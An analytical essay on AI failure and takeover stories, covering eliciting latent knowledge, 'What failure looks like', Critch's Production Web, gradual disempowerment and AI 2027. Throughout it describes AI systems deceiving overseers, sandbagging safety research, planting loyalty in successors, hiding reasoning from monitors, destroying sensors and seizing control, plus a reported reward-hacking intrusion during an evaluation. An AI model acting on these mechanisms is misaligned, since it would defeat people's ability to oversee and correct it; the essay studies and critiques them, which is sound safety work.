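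According to the report, Christiano began with a more ominous case, in which training produces a competent agent with its own aims. That led him to imitative generalization as a way to learn what the agent knows without creating the agent, and the mismatch in concepts then emerged as the obvious core difficulty. The loop did lead him to a real problem, but other people had already found it. He said in the 2021 essay that much of his progress was rediscovering things others already knew.

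### How unlikely a story can be

The most common complaint is that no real neural network thinks like the ones in these stories. Christiano agrees that networks won't simulate atoms or follow tidy rules of logic, but he expects powerful ones to do some things that resemble simple reasoning. He also hasn't seen a safety method that works *because* a network is messy, and he doubts that a method that fails on a simple mind will work on a complicated one.

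That reply is only partly convincing. The Alignment Research Center concedes that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment that suggests this limitation matters in practice. The models answered truthfully in contexts involving a character called Alice and untruthfully in contexts involving one called Bob. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The probes recovered the truth to a significant extent, even though the models' answers were false. This is close to the builder's first strategy of training on easy questions, which the breaker had already defeated with a story. A method can therefore be quite useful even when a failure story shows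 that it isn't guaranteed to work.

Other critics say that the worst case may never happen. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris separates two situations that people tend to confuse. In one, an intelligent opponent is looking for holes in a defense, so it is sensible to assume that it will find them. In the other, gradient descent could produce a dangerous model, but no opponent is steering it toward one, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those it could produce.

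This distinction affects Christiano's stories differently. In the camera story, the AI is searching for the best-looking video, so a single convincing fake may be enough. The human simulator, by contrast, is only something training might produce, and showing that this is possible doesn't establish how often it would happen. Christiano and colleagues admit it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find.

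They assume the worst anyway because a method might work on human-level AI and fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to invent another. Shlegeris compares this to cryptography. Cryptographers assume that someone is reading every message, although usually nobody is, because a code that is secure under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Christiano and colleagues also say that working on paper lets them check many strategies in the time it would take to run one experiment.

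"Plausible" is harder to define. One reader of the 2021 essay offered a story that seems to defeat every training method, in which the developers overlook some circumstance, the AI learns a rule that fails in it, and the circumstance then arises. Christiano answered that he starts from something like this and then asks which rule, which circumstance, and why the result is an AI that kills people. For him, a story is plausible if there is a plausible way to fill in all the remaining details. A network may have a billion details, so he fills in some and then has to decide that he has done enough. He agreed that this takes discretion, and the reader still didn't feel able to use Christiano's method. Christiano notes in the essay that cryptography also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at precise definitions.

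Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since done something similar for the human simulator. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, they define the problem mathematically. In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. Nobody records sunshine, so the developers can't check its answers about that. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct, because an AI that predicts the evaluators' verdicts does just as well in training as an honest one.

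The theorem makes the story much less vague, but it concerns what can be guaranteed and doesn't estimate how likely the story is. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network, which Christiano and colleagues had already judged necessary in 2021.

### Compared with a long scenario

Long scenarios like *AI 2040* are slow to write, whereas the story about atoms takes a paragraph. The short story is also easier to refute. One contradiction refuted its first version, but if a critic shows that an event in a scenario with dates is unlikely, the writers can often say that some other event would have had the same effect. The writer of a short story also doesn't have to find the most likely branch, since a single possible one is enough to show that a method can fail.

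Christiano and colleagues leave out any detail that doesn't affect whether the training strategy works, such as who is president in 2024. That is reasonable for a question about reporters. But the AI Futures Project noticed that verification technology was missing because two governments in its scenario needed it by a certain date. A story about a vault has no governments or dates, so it could not have exposed that gap. Short stories are probably better for finding mechanisms inside a training method, while long scenarios are better for exposing problems of timing and incentives between organizations, and their writers at least try to estimate when something might happen.

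### What became of the problem

Christiano told Filan that some people expected him to work for years without progress until he gave up. He thought he would pretty much know by the end of 2022 if the work wasn't getting anywhere. The 2021 report put his odds that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

ARC still doesn't have one, and it has changed its approach. By 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* presented the problem as one possible use for "heuristic explanations", which are less strict than proofs in accounting for why a network behaves as it does. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a later plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe by analyzing its internal workings instead of waiting for one to happen. It describes work on detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons as "mostly on the back burner". It also treats the difference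 between making the world good and making the user think it is good, which is roughly where the camera story began, as a technical problem that ARC has yet to work out.

Other researchers have turned parts of the problem into experiments. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) focuses on cases like the vault, where an AI interferes with the measurements. Detecting this tampering may be easier than finding arbitrary hidden knowledge, because failed attempts can leave evidence, though the researchers call this view quite speculative.

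In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to check one-digit addition while rewarding it for agreeing with users, even when they were wrong. The model wrongly agreed on 47.4% of the problems before this training and 47.9% after it, so the flawed reward preserved the habit but didn't create it. The second figure alone would look like the predicted failure, in which a model learns to tell a fallible judge what the judge wants to hear. The researchers also trained versions whose prompts stated how suggestible the evaluator was. When they told these versions that the evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, the rate of wrong agreement fell to 21.6% on average, although three of the nine training runs failed to break the habit.

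*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to withhold what it knew about vulnerabilities in code. The paper reports that the model resisted every elicitation method they evaluated, although its written reasoning contained evidence of the answer it was withholding. So a model can keep knowledge from the people questioning it, at least when trained to. None of these experiments shows that ordinary training alone can produce a human simulator.

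There is more real-world evidence for the general worry behind the camera story, that an AI will pursue a good score in ways its developers didn't intend. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now ARC's executive director, argues that no conceptually surprising change is needed to get from a model that hacks Hugging Face for reward to one that tries to take over the US government. He thinks evidence from the last few years has made it look more likely that penalizing bad behavior will teach models to avoid getting caught.

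He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time. If the new approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

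## Stories of gradual loss of control and of failure among many actors

Christiano's stories about cameras and vaults involve one AI and the people training it. Two years before he described that way of working, he wrote about a similar failure across a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). There he doubts the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which one malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. He offers two alternatives, both without named characters or dates.

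One story is about measurement. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, because it can count votes. But this method can't teach it how to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody has a quick measure of that. Machine learning mostly tries many things and does more of whatever works, so it improves persuasion faster than it improves advice.

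In the story, companies, police forces and legislatures hand more and more decisions to such systems. At first, profits and reported safety rise along with what they are supposed to measure. Later, companies make their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and the police keep complaints down by hiding failures and intimidating people who complain. Advisers convince investors who want to do good with their money that they have done so, instead of helping them do it.

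In the story Christiano calls "going out with a whimper," people at first notice these failures and repair the measures. As the world grows too complicated for them, they give the repair work to machines too, which also learn by trial and error to improve some number. A country that tries to stop falls behind the others. There may never be a day when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really do get richer for a while.

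Failure happens because trial and error favors goals that people can measure quickly, and a society that relies on it eventually hands over the job of correcting the measures too. Half of this is an old idea, Goodhart's law, which is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Christiano wrote that none of his concerns were new, but a reader called niplav complained that he hadn't linked to Goodhart's law or any other precedent, so nobody could tell whether he was summarizing published work or ideas that his circle took for granted. Another reader, Tobias Baumann, pointed out that human organizations already pursue goals that are easy to measure. Mowshowitz asked whether the story described the future or just current events.

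The part about repair looks newer. The usual remedy for Goodhart's law is a better measure. In Christiano's story, that works for years but then fails because people now judge the repairs by a measure too. Unlike the bottle factory's owner, who gets the bad news late, Christiano's citizens keep getting good news. They need people who can still judge how things are going without the official numbers, and must keep them in practice before the numbers go wrong. Under the novelty test, the story counts as new because it links Goodhart's law to the loss of any means of correction, which is a more generous verdict than Christiano's own.

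### Systems that seek influence

The other story is about what training might produce by accident. Training tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps the ones that score well. Christiano later gave the example of a policy that wants paperclips in the very distant future. If it understands its situation, it can work out that it has to score well now to have any influence later, so it scores well and training keeps it.

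Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. Many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to fake it.

In the story Christiano calls "going out with a bang," influence-seeking systems spend years being useful. Now and then one fails spectacularly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. Because people get good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into doing more. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack starts a cascade of failures, and the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from grabbing control than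 from cooperating.

He calls it an example of "optimization daemons", an earlier name for systems that arise inside a search for one thing but pursue something else. Kokotajlo matched the plot step by step with Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Zack Davis, another reader, described the plot as the same turn happening piecemeal, in many systems across society.

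A turn by many systems raises a difficulty that Bostrom's version doesn't. Ngo argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have a reason to police one another. He pointed out that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make such coups likely. Wei Dai, a regular commenter on AI risk, replied that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders became warlords without much coordination. Ngo thought it depended on whether each system had about as much power as a company or a country. When he later reread the post for examples of what these systems would do, he found it so vague that he lowered his estimate of how likely the story was.

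This story is an illustration, since its central step is the treacherous turn and Christiano himself named a precedent. Its cascade of failures does suggest checking whether a country could still feed itself if all its automated systems failed in the same week. But hospitals keep backup generators for much the same reason, and this kind of precaution doesn't require a theory of AI goals.

### Why nobody takes control back

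Readers disagreed about how the stories end. A Vox article read the measurement story as being about human irrelevance, and took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. The researcher Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording obscured the robot armies. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. He also conceded that the measurement story was misleading about time, because it covers the last period when people could still do something, perhaps only a year or so, but ends with humanity spreading through the stars as one force among many.

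Others doubted that society would get stuck at all. One reader wrote a post, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, because they couldn't see why the measurement story was likely enough to worry about. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, somewhat expected people to solve the problem by using AI to improve their own reasoning.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, tried to fill the gap. If people can see that their measures have gone wrong, why don't they take control back? Clarke gives five reasons:

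- Anyone who stops first loses out. A police chief who drops a biased crime-prediction system may see reported crime rise, and lose the next promotion.
- People who profit from the systems lobby to keep them.
- It may be genuinely unclear whether anything is wrong. Those who think things are fine can point to excellent statistics, while the worriers have only a vague feeling.
- People lose the skills they would need. Once AI systems do the work of doctors and lawyers, society closes the medical and law schools to save money.
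- The systems resist, because losing control would lower their scores.

Shah thought the last two explained most of the failure, and that seems right. The others explain why people would be slow to fix a problem, but people often do fix problems late.

Clarke's best precedent is the colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had a good reason to trade land for guns and metal tools, since the Musket Wars devastated tribes without guns. Trade made Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for roughly NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once the settlers were established, they began breaking agreements, confiscating land and waging war. Māori did not choose at any single point to give up control of their future, but by 1872 they had lost much of that control.

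Clarke illustrates the harm that measures can do with CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and help decide promotions. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. These figures come from a podcast, so they may be unreliable. Even by the officers' account crime fell a lot, which shows how hard it is to judge the severity of the problem. Clarke leaves severity open, with outcomes ranging from humans slowly dying out, much as insects are now, to people living fairly good lives in a universe they mostly don't control.

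Writing the story forward one period at a time might have exposed the same gap. Christiano had written a sentence or two about some of these obstacles. Clarke separated them, which made it possible to address each one, for example by keeping the medical schools open.

### Keeping the ending and changing the cast

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote one story, the Production Web, and then rewrote it several times with the same ending.

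The story begins with software that helps managers run a company. The software can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Heavily automated firms in construction, materials and utilities start trading mostly with one another, too fast for anyone to follow. Human-run banks slow them down, so the firms switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. The firms sell people wonderful things very cheaply, so nobody can show a court that they have done any harm. Even their own boards can't tell whether they are serving humanity or just appeasing it. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended to shut down, and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The machines gradually use up the farmland, the drinking water and the oxygen.

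In another version, the software replaces engineers first and managers later. In a third, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports from everyone. But a few countries relax their rules to attract the new companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. In the fastest version, which takes a year or two, software organizations that trade in a currency called GasCoin win over the public with free houses, and give some homeowners cars and yachts so they won't press for regulation.

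Critch finds that all the versions share competitive pressure to produce. This pressure works as a control loop, correcting departures from its course as a thermostat corrects the temperature. If one firm holds back, another takes its customers, and business leaves a country that tightens its rules. The outcome is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, as long as both eventually do.

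Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP, a process that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone distracts one friend, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind. Critch thinks something similar may be true of AI, in which case fixing or shutting down one company's system won't be enough, and people will have to reduce the pressure on all the companies.

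Critch does the same with a much shorter story called Flash War. Two countries each build AI to watch the other's weapons and promise total retaliation for any attack. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. In one version the retaliation is automatic, and in another human officers decide to retaliate based on false information from the AI. Giving humans the decision doesn't prevent the disaster, because each country still relies on huge threats to deter the other's huge threats.

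This technique is good at reducing a plot to a candidate mechanism, here competition, but it can't show that the mechanism causes the ending. Critch wrote every version to end in extinction. A stronger test would weaken the competition and see whether extinction still follows. In every version, the companies' real objectives are also vast networks of numbers that nobody can read, left over from whatever training once made the firms productive, and this could equally well be the cause.

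The Production Web is an illustration under the novelty test, mostly because a forerunner that Critch himself credits contains nearly the whole chain of events. In 2016 Scott Alexander described an "ascended economy", a self-contained network of companies that run without people and whose activity gradually stops reflecting human values. In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger noted that market forces could create such an economy without anyone planning it. Critch also credits work on AI companies racing to lower their safety standards, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of "structural risk", and Alexander's essay about Moloch, his name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. He sees a strong resemblance to Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac", too. Critch adds a way of checking which details of a story matter, which other writers could use on plots unrelated to factories.

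### Where an aligned firm would turn on its owners

Christiano thought Critch's explanation was wrong. A firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would also automate, trade with the other firms and produce as much as it could, so he asked at what point it would use its resources against its owners. If oxygen were running out, the shareholders would presumably want air, and the machines that secure electricity for the factories could put the same effort into securing air for them. An honest AI chief executive could also explain to the board where things were heading.

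Critch answered with a scene that wasn't in the original stories. At first the AI chief executive checks in with the board regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without them. The AI warns that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants, and the board tells it to do it anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they can't agree to end the practice, partly because of antitrust law. The company becomes less aligned with human values even though the AI has followed its instructions.

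Christiano disagreed, arguing that an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while knowingly heading toward their deaths is clearly misaligned. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding "nearly aligned" up to "aligned" because small shortfalls can compound. For example, 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost 0.

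One reader suggested that they really disagreed about how hard the check-ins are. If a few people could do a check-in in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned and the boards' haste is the main problem. If a check-in takes a large share of the effort that went into training the AI, the boards never had a system they could trust.

Another reader pointed out that firms already aim to raise their share price, which isn't the same as helping their shareholders, since a person can own stock in a company that is poisoning their town.

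Shulman sided with Christiano because he thought governments could stop the race. At the time, the United States produced over $20 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. Such countries regulate companies and invade small nations for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers honestly told them that the race would kill everyone, including the leaders themselves, they would be few enough to make a deal and would have every reason to. Critch still put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most.

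The story that best supports Critch may be a version of Flash War that a reader wrote during the discussion. The AI systems in it are honest and loyal but bad at bargaining. Leaders trust them with military threats because the systems are so good at everything else, and the systems sincerely recommend commitments that end in annihilation. Shulman doubted that systems powerful enough to be given this job would be so bad at predicting the result. His objection is reasonable but far from certain.

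The Production Web doesn't work nearly as well for this purpose. Its ending depends on machines that let their owners suffocate. Competition explains why people might knowingly put such machines in charge, but it doesn't explain by itself why the machines would behave that way.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about what an additional researcher should work on. Critch expected companies to pay for alignment anyway, because they want their products to follow instructions. He therefore thought bargaining between companies and countries was the neglected problem. Christiano replied that a company might be content with a system that only appears to do a good job.

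### One plot, two diagnoses

Critch's post reminded Christiano of a story he had drafted a few months earlier, which he published in April 2021 as *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. "Outer" means that the machines pursue a natural extension of what training rewarded, and the failure comes from what was rewarded. He thought the story made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he didn't offer it as a forecast.

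People invest heavily in automated factories that build parts for other automated factories. Soon nobody understands what the factories do, so people judge them by results. An AI financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city report that all is well.

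People fix each of these problems by penalizing the AI whenever a fraud comes to light, even months later. They also add cameras and audit the auditors. This works, and life gets better. But the systems are learning to avoid anything that people will eventually discover, and before long machines are building the cameras too. One AI watchdog always finds danger when asked to look for it, another reports that everything is fine, and neither can explain itself in terms people understand. In the end, machines destroy the sensors faster than anyone can notice, seize the data centers and fill the records with good news forever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

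Christiano diagnoses all the machines as misaligned. Each one looks for a plan that people will approve of in hindsight, and together they produce a world that looks good in hindsight. The remedy would be AI that tells people honestly what is going on.

The same plot supports Critch's diagnosis. Halfway through the story, people still understand enough to shut everything down, and many are frightened. They carry on because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant, and their AI systems can show them forecasts of this happening. The remedy in this case would be an agreement between the United States and China, preferably made before either feels that stopping is too risky.

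Critch's own technique helps here. If the watchdogs are honest and everything else stays the same, people learn of the danger in time but still need a deal with China before they can act. If there is a deal but the watchdogs still can't explain themselves, people can halt construction while experts take the factories apart, but they can't safely start again until somebody builds machines they can trust. So an agreement gives people time, but they need alignment to make the delay worthwhile. Christiano came close to saying this when he listed better alignment, advance deals and a competent world government among the things that could have prevented the disaster.

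The story illustrates a mechanism already described in *What failure looks like*. Christiano calls it the latest in a long line of gradually improving stories and says that a wider community shaped it. The extra detail makes clear, where the earlier version only hinted, that each repair lengthens the time a fraud has to stay hidden. Fewer scandals could therefore mean that the machines have become more honest, or just that they have become better at planning ahead.

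### The same worry as an argument

All these stories start in a world where companies and governments serve people tolerably well, and then something goes wrong. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) asked why institutions serve people at all, instead of telling a story.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people influence institutions in two ways. They steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. They also influence them because institutions need people to do work, pay taxes and follow orders. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

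Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. A person can buy a coffee because they have earned money and because farmers, drivers and baristas want it. If AI does the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to sell what people want. Investors could still get rich while most economic activity consisted of machines building things for other machines.

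Governments need their citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and those soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that taxed AI companies and employed AI police would need its citizens even less than an oil state does.

The argument about culture is that AI could remove a rough limit on how harmful ideologies can get. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, but ideas that AI systems can write, spread and preserve for one another would not depend on human followers to survive. Kulveit and colleagues offer a small early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few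 lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, so it is evidence that a pattern of behavior can spread this way, but not that a dangerous one will.

Institutions could drift away from what people want even if each AI did exactly what its user asked, with no sudden jump in ability and no plot by the AIs. The paper is closer to Critch than to Christiano on this point.

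Leaving out the plot made it easier to see why solving one problem can worsen another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes the AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. Many stories would end happily there, even though the citizens now depend entirely on a state that no longer depends on them, and have to hope that it stays generous. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

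It also let them cover more than one course of events. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and even get richer but no longer decide much. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food, because machines make more profitable use of the same resources.

Nearly every step in *Gradual Disempowerment* has a precedent. Scholars had studied oil states since at least the 1980s, and the paper cites both Alexander's ascended economy and *What failure looks like*. But combining these ideas has practical consequences. It implies that making each AI obey its user isn't enough, that a basic income could protect people in one way while making them more vulnerable in another, and that people should keep track of how much institutions still need them. These consequences make the combination a new contribution, with a stronger claim to novelty than the measurement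 story because it changes the advice more. *Gradual Disempowerment* is also the only one of these works that isn't a story.

### Measuring the decline, and resisting it

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. Some of these would be hard to measure. For example, a manager who approves whatever the software recommends would probably count as a human decision-maker in most surveys.

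Ordinary statistics could also mislead. The paper includes a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which machines take over every task within a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If the real economy behaved like that, rising pay would be poor evidence of safety, because wages might peak shortly before they collapse.

Others have since turned the idea into diagrams. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces a gradual disempowerment scenario to a flowchart in which AI becomes capable, companies use it widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to survive. The paper sensibly recommends managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. But the flowchart leaves out the state and culture, and with them the reason why meeting people's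 needs might not be enough, so the scenario becomes close to an ordinary worry about unemployment.

The most serious recent objection comes from Jedlička (2026), who argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual decline contain only feedback that makes things worse. In these accounts, hardly anybody fights back as society slides toward catastrophe, which isn't how people have usually responded to new technology. He makes the same complaint about a 2025 scenario by Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms accumulate until society collapses. A model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, also from 2025, goes further and assumes that nothing except limited resources will interrupt AI's progress.

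This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, while governments with AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. But this explains only why resistance might fail, not what effects it would have along the way. Even a failed strike can delay automation by years or bring a different party to power.

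Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Even a sound bank fails if enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the AI exists. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity. It could stop a slow decline or start a conflict that is worse.

The story form might have helped here. Someone who writes "human influence declines" can leave out the people who are losing it. A novelist, or a player in one of Kokotajlo's tabletop exercises, would have to decide what the truck drivers' union does after the layoffs, and whether soldiers about to lose their own jobs to machines agree to break up a strike.

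## Stories of AI takeover, including AI 2027

In a takeover story, an AI plans to take control from people, whereas in stories of gradual decline people can lose control without any AI having planned it. Most takeover stories rest on an argument from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If an AI has aims its developers didn't intend and acts on them while people can still retrain it or switch it off, they will do so, and the AI won't achieve its aims. So it cooperates while it is weak and acts once it expects to win. This is the "treacherous turn" that Kokotajlo recognized in Christiano's story about influence-seeking systems.

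Passing tests is weak evidence that an AI has good aims, because a clever AI with bad aims would also behave well in them. Bostrom illustrated this with a failure story. For years, smarter machines are also safer; smarter driverless cars, for example, crash less often. The people who predicted disaster have been wrong so many times that nobody listens to them. Then developers test a very capable AI, find that it behaves well, and release it.

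All of that was in print by 2014, so a later story needs more than a patient, deceptive AI to count as a discovery.

### One vote and two endings

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is by March 2027 running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. China has already stolen the previous model. Agent-4 follows in September, and its 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people, so each does about a year of thinking every week.

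Agent-4's training mostly rewarded it for succeeding at difficult tasks. A small part was meant to make it honest, but OpenBrain could check the answers in only a few subjects. In the others, the training rewarded claims that looked honest, whether or not they were. Agent-4 ends up caring about success and about pushing AI research forward, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as constraints, much as a chief executive treats regulations.

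Agent-4 will also help design its successor, Agent-5, and plans to make it loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain's rules. It deliberately does poor work on the safety research most likely to expose it. OpenBrain's monitors find suspicious but inconclusive signs. A whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

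In the race ending, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4. Its successor, Agent-5, becomes the best adviser anyone in Washington has ever had. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The American and Chinese AIs each warn their own military about the other side's terrifying new weapons, and each military hands over more control. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. They promise that it will want both nations to flourish, but it actually serves the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 it kills nearly all people with biological weapons because they have become an obstacle to its factories.

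In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the channel through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. When researchers question the copies separately, the copies contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. It then builds a less capable model, Safer-1, that has to reason in English. To protect the American lead, the President has OpenBrain absorb its rivals' computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. By mid-2028 the American AI is aligned but the Chinese one isn't. The Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government, and the American AI reports the offer to the White House. The two AIs design a Consensus-1 in this ending too. Humans stay in charge, but only the 10 to 20 executives and officials on the committee that controls the American AI.

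Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* as the most likely way for humans to keep control from that starting point. They don't recommend either ending, and published their recommendations later, in *AI 2040*.

Bayesian Investor's *AI 2027 Thoughts* (2025) lists four contested assumptions behind the scenario: that a small lead in AI is enough to conquer the world, that alignment is hard, that deception is hard to detect, and that companies are less careful than they need to be. The AI 2027 team does little to defend these assumptions, which the reviewer thinks is probably wise, because earlier debates about them weren't very productive. The reviewer expects the team to be about right on two of the four and a bit too pessimistic on the others, but hesitates to bet on which two.

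### Where the six mechanisms came from

**AI speeding up AI research.** The statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" of this kind in 1965. *AI 2027* adds estimates of the speed. For example, the team thinks it would take human researchers about 3.5 years, or 42 months, to get from an AI that is superhuman at coding to one that is superhuman at all AI research. With AI help, the work goes 5 times faster at the start of that stretch and 25 times faster at the end. If the speedup grows exponentially as the gap closes, the time needed is

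(42 / 5) × (1 − 1/5) / ln 5 ≈ 4.2 months.

That matches the team's median of about four months. The numbers could be badly wrong, but they are useful to anyone planning a response. The mechanism doesn't depend on them, so this is an illustration.

AI 2027 describes models that reason in a form people can't read, which it calls "neuralese". When a model reasons in writing, each step passes on one token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of around 100,000, or about 17 bits of information. Inside the network, the same step involves thousands of numbers. Neuralese feeds those numbers straight back into the model, which could carry over 1,000 times as much information. AI 2027 cites a 2024 Meta paper by Hao and colleagues that put the idea into practice. In 2025, neuralese made training less efficient, and the AI 2027 team knew of no leading company that used it in its best models. In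 the story, research has largely solved the efficiency problem by the spring of 2027.

In D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, an American defense computer makes contact with its Soviet counterpart, and the scientists soon can't follow their conversation. The related problem for language models was also known before AI 2027. In 2022 the researcher Tamera Lanham proposed overseeing them by reading the reasoning they write out, which only works while that writing reflects how they really reach their answers. So AI 2027 also illustrates a known problem, though it is much more technically informed than the novel.

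**An AI shaping its successor's aims.** In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would try to preserve its goals, because a future version with different goals wouldn't pursue the current ones. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming AIs discussed the possibility that an AI would sabotage the alignment research people gave it to do. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 does both. Unusually, Agent-4 isn't sure what its own goals are, because it has a jumble of drives and can't tell which ones it would endorse on reflection. It therefore gives its successor, Agent-5, the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 and leaves the details for later. This uncertainty makes Agent-4 a better character but doesn't change the earlier warning to developers.

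***AI 2027* predicts that hacking will be the first AI skill to matter between states.** In its forecast, governments worry about AI hackers before AI-made bioweapons. This is useful because it suggests which officials will get involved first. Bostrom's 2014 book had already included hacking among the abilities that could help an AI take over, and the forecast doesn't add a new failure mechanism because it doesn't explain how any harm comes about.

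One failure in *AI 2027* is that control rests with a few insiders. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which imagines a small group of "conditioners" who can shape all later generations as they please. Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart take that role in the race ending, and the oversight committee takes it in the slowdown ending. The team also quotes an old email in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk and Sam Altman against a structure that would let one person become a dictator.

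An appendix to AI 2027 explains how a power grab might work. A few people could give the AIs a secret loyalty and have them pass it on to their successors. Or a chief executive whom the AIs already obey could order them to make the next generation loyal to the chief executive personally, which probably wouldn't be illegal. Either way, the plotters would need no human soldiers. This is an illustration, but the appendix is more practical than Lewis because it suggests safeguards, such as training automated researchers to refuse to help anyone secretly change a future AI's goals.

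In one story, rival AIs design the system that enforces a treaty between two countries. Each country replaces its AI chips in stages with chips that can run only the treaty's AI. If one government backs out when the replacement is, say, 30% done, it has to fight the part of its own infrastructure that already runs the treaty's AI, as well as everything its rival has. The plan is attractive because neither government needs to trust the other.

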